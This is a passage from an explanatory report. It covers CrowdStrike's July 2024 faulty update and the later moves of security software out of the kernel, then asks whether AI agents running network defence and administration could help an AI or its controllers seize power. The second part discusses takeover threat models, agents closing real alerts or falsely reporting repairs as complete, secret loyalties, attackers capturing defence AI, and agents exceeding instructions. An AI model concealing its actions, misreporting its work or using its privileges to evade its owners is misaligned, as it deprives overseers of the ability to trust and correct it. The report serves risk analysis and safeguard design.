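A hypothetical vendor that earns $1 billion a year from sensors would have 20 million devices at an average price of $50 per device, or 10 million at $100. If half of that revenue actually came from other products, both estimates would fall by half. A vendor with expensive products can therefore have the highest revenue but be on fewer machines than its competitors.

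None of these figures is enough to establish a market share for CrowdStrike or Microsoft, and they don't cover SentinelOne, Sophos or other competitors. The number of devices that receive a vendor's updates or can be controlled from its console would be the most useful figure for estimating how far the vendor's mistake could spread.

### The update that crashed 8.5 million machines

One of the two ways CrowdStrike updates its Falcon sensor is to release a new version of the sensor itself, including its code and AI models. CrowdStrike tests each release on its own computers, gives it to early adopters and then offers it to everyone. Customers can install it at once or stay one or two versions behind.

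The second is what CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, data that specify which patterns of behaviour the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike sends this content from the cloud so that sensors can recognize a new attack without a software update. In July 2024, it didn't release the content in stages, and a customer that had deliberately stayed a version behind on the sensor software could still receive new content immediately.

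CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the sensor's code and its detection rules. CrowdStrike's engineers write each rule by filling in a template that is part of the sensor's code. In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The template had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

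The missing value went unnoticed for almost five months because all the tests and the first rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never needed to read the missing one. The tests included 12 automated cases that CrowdStrike had chosen for the template, and a stress test that it passed on 5 March. The first rule went out the same day, and three more followed in April without trouble.

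On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific condition in the 21st field. The failure then happened as follows:

1. CrowdStrike's checking program, the Content Validator, examined the new rules. It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it passed them.
2. CrowdStrike sent the rules to Windows sensors in a file called Channel File 291.
3. The next time Windows notified a sensor about this kind of communication, the sensor tried to compare the 21st value with the new rule.
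4. The sensor's list held only 20 values, each an address in memory. The sensor read past the end of the list and treated whatever came next as another address.
5. The code checked that this address wasn't empty. It wasn't, but it didn't point to valid memory either.
6. The driver tried to read from it. Because the driver ran in the kernel, Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's safeguards did not test for this fault. The validator checked the rules against the template but not against the code that supplied the values. CrowdStrike had confidence in the template because earlier rules had worked, but those rules had not tested the faulty part. As with the AWS outage of October 2025, several conditions had to coincide, but here any machine that received the file could meet them within moments.

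CrowdStrike describes Rapid Response Content as behavioural rules, separate from the sensor's AI models. The models shipped with sensor releases, which CrowdStrike tested more thoroughly and rolled out more slowly than Rapid Response Content. The crash was caused by a data file that engineers changed often and considered less risky than code.

### The spread and the repair

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Windows computers could crash if they had sensor version 7.11 or later and received the file during that period. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, an average of about 109,000 a minute.

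Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many organizations that run important services use CrowdStrike. SC Media's *CrowdStrike outage leads Microsoft to plan more ‘security capabilities outside of kernel’* lists airports, hospitals and financial institutions among those affected. A count of devices gives a laptop and a hospital server equal weight, although the consequences of losing them are very different.

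Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't remove it from those that had, and many of these crashed again each time they started. The repair, described in GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*, was to start the computer in safe mode, which loads few drivers, and delete the file. Staff had to do this on each computer unless they found a way to automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If each repair took ten minutes, a company with 5,000 crashed computers would need more than 830 hours of work.

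CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level the week before the update by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. The company says this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the affected machines recovered. For example, if half of the machines had crashed, 6% of those could still have been down when 97% of all sensors were online.

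If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of these machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came so quickly that even a short wait would probably have revealed the fault.

### Staged updates and customer control

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of a list. It also began testing every field with specific conditions and hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code. These measures address this fault and similar ones, but staged release matters more for unknown faults because it can limit the damage even if nobody predicted the cause.

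CrowdStrike says it now sends new rules to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups. Between groups, the company collects data on crashes, false alarms and performance, and can withdraw the rules if it finds a problem. Customers can choose where and when to install new content. For example, a hospital could use the latest rules on office laptops and wait a day before installing them on computers that clinicians depend on.

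Waiting between groups also delays protection. With four groups and an hour between them, the last group would get a new rule three hours after the first. By then, an average attacker would have moved to other machines. A vendor might therefore want a shorter wait for a rule against an attack already in progress, although an urgent rule is more likely to contain a mistake.

According to Microsoft's *Windows security*, members of its partner programme for security vendors must release all updates to security products gradually, in groups, and monitor the effects. Microsoft also announced Quick Machine Recovery, which is meant to let administrators repair computers remotely after a widespread failure. In 2024, much of the delay in recovery came from having to reach each computer in person.

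Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft can now update its EDR sensor without waiting for the monthly Windows update. The change began with Windows 10 in late May 2026, and Microsoft expected to finish by the autumn. Most updates don't require a restart. The change lets Microsoft improve detection sooner, but it also gives the company another fast way to reach many machines, which makes gradual release more important.

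### Moving security software out of the kernel

The Windows Resiliency Initiative is Microsoft's programme to prevent failures like the one in July 2024 and speed up recovery from them. One of its aims is to let security products run in user mode. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised selected vendors a private preview of the platform needed for this in July 2025. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*.

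Windows does the work that has to happen in the kernel. When a program tries to change a file, for example, Windows notifies the security product, which runs in user mode and can send back a request to block the change. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports that the first version covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows stores settings) and the system that manages access to resources. Network traffic isn't on that list, so a sensor that monitors it in the kernel may still need its own driver.

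Vendors could start using the platform in November 2026, but most had not yet planned to support it by then:

| Product | Planned support |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender Antivirus Free, Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft Defender | First quarter of 2027, as a preview |
| ESET Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne Singularity, Trellix EDRF, TrendAI Vision One | First half of 2027 |

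A vendor that supports the platform may still keep its product in the kernel. According to IlSoftware.it, CrowdStrike presents the platform as an addition to Falcon's kernel protections, and Microsoft hasn't banned security drivers. Moving out of the kernel was therefore optional in late 2026, and vendors were beginning to do it. Many computers will probably have sensors in the kernel for years.

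Competition is one reason for caution. According to SC Media, Microsoft tried to restrict access to the kernel in Windows Vista in 2006, but changed course after protests from Symantec and McAfee and concerns from the European Commission. In 2024, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, objected to a kernel closed to everyone except Microsoft. His objection would be much weaker if Defender had to use the same platform as its competitors, with no extra access. A preview of Defender on the platform is a step towards this, but it doesn't show that Defender will give up its own kernel components.

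A shared platform also makes more vendors dependent on Microsoft's code. If the platform failed to report certain file changes, every product that relied on it for those reports could miss the same attack. With separate drivers, a fault in one vendor's product seldom affects another's.

### What leaving the kernel would change

If CrowdStrike's sensor had processed its rules in user mode in July 2024, the same error would probably have crashed the sensor instead of Windows. Hospitals and airports could have kept working, and CrowdStrike could have sent a corrected file to machines that were still online. Until that file arrived, those machines might have had little or no protection, especially if the sensor restarted, read the faulty file and crashed again.

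A sensor that works properly in user mode can still block the wrong program. If a new rule mistook a payroll program for ransomware, the sensor could have Windows block it on every computer. A rule that blocked an essential part of Windows might stop a machine from starting. IlSoftware.it reports that the new platform has ways to recover when a product or rule causes startup problems, but a computer can start normally with its payroll program still blocked.

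Vendors may find it harder to guarantee that their software resists removal when it runs outside the kernel. Microsoft offers them protected processes, which other programs can't easily close, and isolated areas of memory for sensitive code. These protections may be strong enough for most purposes, but vendors will have to test them against attackers who already have administrator rights.

The commands in the console would stay much the same. A user-mode sensor can still isolate a machine, and a script that deletes files doesn't need a kernel driver. Device-management software, such as Microsoft's Intune, can erase a company's laptops remotely using functions built into the operating system. Companies need this when an employee loses a laptop.

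Suppose an attacker steals the password of an administrator who manages 20,000 computers, gets past any further sign-in checks and sends them all an erase command. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the sensor or a malicious program on the computers. The command comes from a valid account and uses a normal function, so the computers will probably carry it out. Anti-tampering protection may not help, because administrators can often switch a sensor off from the console even if they can't remove it from the computer itself.

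An AI agent with the same permissions could send the same order by mistake, for example if it confused a list of lost laptops with a list of all laptops. A staged update wouldn't prevent this, because the order doesn't come through the vendor's update channel, so the customer has to limit what the console allows.

A company could require a second administrator to confirm any order to erase machines, and cap how many can be erased per hour, as suggested earlier for runbooks. With a cap of 20 an hour, the attacker or the agent would need about six weeks to erase all 20,000. The company could also let an agent isolate laptops but not run scripts, erase machines or change its own permissions. These limits protect against a stolen administrator account only if that account can't remove them.

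## Why control of defence and administration matters strategically

An intruder in a company's network has to find a way in, get an administrator's permissions and avoid the security team. An AI system that runs and defends the network starts with part of this already done. Some writers on AI risk worry that such systems could help an AI, or whoever directs it, gain power far beyond one company.

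The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder might also need to be safe from any future attack. Someone who shut down half the world's hospitals and banks for a week would cause a catastrophe but might not control anyone afterwards.

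### From access to dependence

The argument has four steps:

1. The AI system already has privileges, so it doesn't need to break in.
2. It influences what people learn about events on the network, including its own actions.
3. It can reach many machines at once.
4. Its owner can't remove it without great cost.

The products described earlier differ greatly in the privileges they hold. AWS DevOps Agent gets credentials for one approved change at a time, whereas an administrator can let Azure SRE Agent make changes on its own. Microsoft's attack disruption has stronger standing privileges, but Microsoft built it to carry out a short list of containment actions, so it can lock people out more easily than it can take over their systems.

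The most important privilege is the ability to change privileges. If an administrator lets Azure SRE Agent assign roles, the agent could grant another account access that nobody intended it to have. An agent without that permission has to work within the limits its owner set, unless those limits contain a mistake. The PocketOS agent found such a mistake, a token that gave access to the company's whole Railway account.

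An agent can mislead people without altering a log, by closing the alert on a real attack or reporting an unfinished repair as complete. Agents often did the latter in Fu and colleagues' tests, probably by mistake, but an AI system with something to hide could do it on purpose. The raw log is harder to falsify. AWS keeps its CloudTrail log outside the agent's software, so an auditor could compare it with the agent's report. However, companies buy agents partly so that people don't have to read logs, and many may never make the comparison.

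An agent in a security console usually works for one customer. It may reach thousands of computers, but they all belong to that customer. A vendor's update channel has no such boundary, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Separate agents could also do harm together if they had the same fault. Suppose ten companies each run one agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of doing something harmful in a given week. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all ten do so in the same week is:

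0.01¹⁰ = 1 in 100 billion billion

If all ten run on the same language model and a single event, such as a faulty model update, triggers them all, the chance could be as high as 1%. Microsoft and AWS both use OpenAI's models in security products, though differences in tools and permissions would probably make the products' mistakes less alike.

Switching an agent off takes minutes, but people then have to do its work. A typical SOC could triage 100 alerts a day by hand, but not the 4,500 in Fuchs's example.

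This cost also affects how suspicious an owner has to be before removing the agent makes sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving a compromised agent in place would do $5 million of damage, and that working without it during an investigation would cost $200,000. Switching it off is cheaper if the chance that it's compromised is above:

$200,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 4%

If the company's staff could take over for only $20,000, the threshold would be 0.4%. Dependence on an agent can therefore keep it in place even when nobody fully trusts it, and a company that regularly practises working without its agent can justify removing it on weaker evidence.

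### Who might use the position

| Actor | Has from the start | Still needs | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI pursuing its own aims | The permissions that customers gave each copy | Lasting aims that its copies share, and a way to act together unnoticed | Agents exceeded their instructions in some of the accidental deletions, but the public accounts describe mistakes |
| A vendor or insider directing it | The update channel and customers' trust | Colleagues who cooperate or don't notice | CrowdStrike's faulty update spread for 78 minutes before the company withdrew it |
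| An outsider who captures it | An intention to do harm | A stolen account or a way to deceive the agent, and time before anyone notices | Agents chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of Pasquini and colleagues' trials |

It's very uncertain whether AI systems would seek influence for themselves. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay on how humans could lose control of AI, explains how this might happen. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well. A system that sought influence would also perform well, because this would earn it more responsibility, so training might not remove it. If people then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed honest, they would be rewarding the appearance of honesty.

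Christiano doesn't claim to know how often this would occur. He also sees a reason for hope in the fact that developers change their systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about insiders. People who seize power have always needed many others to carry out their orders, and those others could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. They also warn of secret loyalties, which someone builds into an AI system and others can't easily detect, and of small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI.

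Their report focuses on AI developers, governments and armed forces and says little about routine IT work, but its reasoning also applies to a security vendor. An employee who wanted to send customers a harmful update would normally have to get it past the colleagues who test and release it. If agents did that work and obeyed the employee, fewer people could object.

How much an outside attacker gains depends on what they capture. One customer's administrator account gives access to that customer's machines, while a vendor's release system could give access to every customer's machines. Deceiving an agent with false log entries usually gives less, because the attacker is limited to actions the agent can take.

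The safeguards differ too. Requiring a second person's approval can stop an AI or an outsider but does little against an insider who chooses the approvers. Changing a stolen password can shut out an outsider but wouldn't change harmful aims that an AI had learned in training. The actors can also help one another unintentionally. A leader who used AI to seize power would have to give it very wide access, and an AI with its own aims could use that access against the leader.

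### Access, dependence and concentration

Bostrom focuses largely on how an AI system could gain access. He includes hacking among the abilities a superintelligent system could use to take control of computers, money and infrastructure. An operations agent might already have access to some of these. Bostrom wrote before companies had such agents, and he says little about how owners grant and withdraw an agent's permissions.

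According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he also argues that many of the things that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not stop an AI. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might do so.

Even an overwhelming weapon may not bring control, however. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities soon after building the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing to Germany, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A mass shutdown of computers would leave its victims more able to fight back than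 an atomic attack would have left the Soviet Union.

Christiano puts more weight on dependence. In his scenario, AI systems gain influence by being useful, and they behave well as long as people could recover from losing them. Once people could no longer recover from many systems failing together, influence-seeking systems would have less reason to cooperate. He expects the failure to come when society is already under strain, such as during a war or a serious cyberattack. A company would also find it hardest to switch off its security agents at such a time.

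Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking AI systems "immune systems", and argues that they work only if the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge. If AI can outthink people, the suppressor must also be AI, and it may have learned to seek influence too. A company that used one agent to audit another would have this problem if it couldn't be sure that either was trustworthy. But Christiano doesn't discuss permissions, logs or backups, so his essay can't be used to tell when a company or a country has lost the ability to recover.

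Recovery also depends on what people know. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that people often have to understand a field quite well before they deploy AI in it, but that AI may take over this work too. For instance, a team that had an agent connect itself to the company's systems might not know enough to run them without it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power and every AI system does what its owner asks. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work. If AI does that work better, competition will push organizations to use it, and those that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind. People could then lose influence.

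One example Kulveit and colleagues give is a state's police, intelligence services and military. Governments need human officers, who can refuse orders. Security operations have a smaller version of this check. An analyst told to search employees' mail for signs of union activity might refuse or warn a colleague, whereas an agent with the right permission might run the search. But they write about whole societies, and leave open how much of people's influence depends on jobs like the analyst's.

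They also warn that using one institution to control another can shift power to the controller. Something similar could happen if a company installed a security agent to supervise its operations agents, because the supervisor would need access to much of what they do.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, argues that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. Companies have sometimes limited automation in operations. For example, AWS switched off the automation behind its October 2025 outage, and Amazon's retail business began to require senior approval for some AI-assisted changes. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, competition will eventually weaken such limits, but these cases are too recent to show whether it will.

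### Objections and replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and expect organizations to adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that even a very capable system has little power unless people give it access, and that people can limit this access with methods they already use for other technology, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They also expect that a system will have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

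Several of the products described earlier fit this view. A customer can revoke the role that lets AWS DevOps Agent make changes and still use the agent for investigations, and Microsoft recommends a trial period before Azure SRE Agent acts alone. By Christiano's reasoning, a system that wanted influence would behave well during the trial. Narrow permissions would still restrict it afterwards, but customers have a reason to widen them whenever the agent can't complete a repair.

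*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Its author also opposes slowing work on defence while adversaries improve their attacks. A person can therefore think AI is unusually dangerous and still want more of it in security operations.

AI defence may deny other attackers an advantage. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment in the conflict favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They suggest that this may help people understand the effects of AI that scales up existing capabilities.

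A much simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side has the same independent chance p of finding each flaw, and defenders repair every flaw they find before attackers can use it. The average number of flaws that attackers can use is:

10 × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10%, attackers can use 0.9 flaws. At 50%, they can use 2.5, because they find more and the defenders still miss half. The number falls to 0.9 at 90% and to 0.1 at 99%.

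The calculation assumes that the defenders make the repairs. If attackers controlled the defenders' AI system, they could see what it found and hold back the repairs. They could then use every flaw that either side found:

10 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

When p is 90%, this gives 9.9 flaws, 11 times as many as before. When p is 10%, it gives 1.9, only about twice as many. In this example, the better the defence is, the more an attacker gains by capturing it.

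A second vendor could restore most of the protection. If its system also found and repaired 90% of the flaws, only about one of the 9.9 would remain for attackers. This works only if the second system finds flaws independently and the captured system can't block its repairs.

Many companies already use several vendors, but often for different jobs. If one vendor protects the laptops, another manages logins and a third runs the cloud servers, none of them can replace the others, and each could stop much of the business on its own. This division still makes it harder for one vendor to control everything.

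Control of computers doesn't automatically bring control of people or territory. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's agent, and a government can send police to the provider's buildings. In the discussion on KatjaGrace's page, Paul Christiano argued that a firm that dominated the economy through AI would more likely have its assets seized by force than get away with stealing the world's resources. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast gains in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

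Others in the discussion thought an AI could succeed with less. One suggested it might need only a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Daniel Kokotajlo compared an AI to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of local rebels, and suggested it could also work through human factions. These replies explain why an AI might not need its own robots or soldiers, but not how administering a company's servers would win it an army. In Christiano's 2019 scenario, military leaders find their orders ignored, but only after armed forces have come to depend heavily on automation.

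### What an administrative position adds to an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). These agents had no administrative role at Hugging Face, so AI agents can evidently do harm without one.

An administrative position would mainly make misuse harder to notice and slower to stop. An operations agent searches logs and changes settings as part of its ordinary work, so misuse may stand out less than a stranger's activity. If the agent also triages alerts, it may influence whether anyone investigates. After an ordinary break-in, the victim tries to shut out every account it doesn't recognize, but may keep its own agent running to help with the recovery.

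The position also has drawbacks for anyone who wants to misuse it. The owner knows the agent exists and can look up its permissions and test it. Cloud logs may record its requests under its own identity, and the owner can withdraw its access without searching for a hidden intruder. These checks help only if the owner uses them and the agent can't change its own permissions.

### Conditions for a decisive advantage

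Control of defence and administration would have to meet six conditions together to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage:

| Condition | Evidence that it could hold | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wide privileges in many important organizations | A single vendor's update affected millions of machines in 2024 | Operations agents usually work for one customer, and some need approval for every change |
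| Freedom to act before anyone objects | Microsoft's attack disruption and Azure SRE Agent's Autonomous mode don't wait for approval | The share of changes that agents make without approval is unknown |
| Joint action by many copies or products | Copies can share updates, and some products share outside models | The accidental deletions each involved one organization |
| Concealment until it's too late to respond | Agents close alerts and report on their own work | Cloud providers keep separate logs, and customers notice outages |
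| Removal or recovery that comes too late | Some organizations have too many alerts to handle by hand, and damaged tools slowed AWS's recovery in 2025 | AWS recovered within a day, and about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online ten days after its faulty update |
| Lasting physical or political control | Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues describe how it could follow from automating armies, police and government | None of the cases in cloud or security operations came close to this |

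If each condition had a 50% chance of holding once the ones above it held, the chance of all six holding would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%, and nobody has the data to choose between such figures.

A long list of conditions can also make an outcome look less likely than it is, because one event may satisfy several of them. For example, control of a major vendor's updates could bring wide privileges, freedom to act and joint action at once. Christiano makes the related point that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely, although he thinks the general danger is serious.

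The least evidence exists for lasting physical or political control, which separates a decisive advantage from great harm. An insider at a security vendor might be able to deliberately crash millions of machines, and could do so when hospitals or armed forces needed them most. The insider would still have no way to govern the people affected, and should expect them to rebuild their systems without the vendor.
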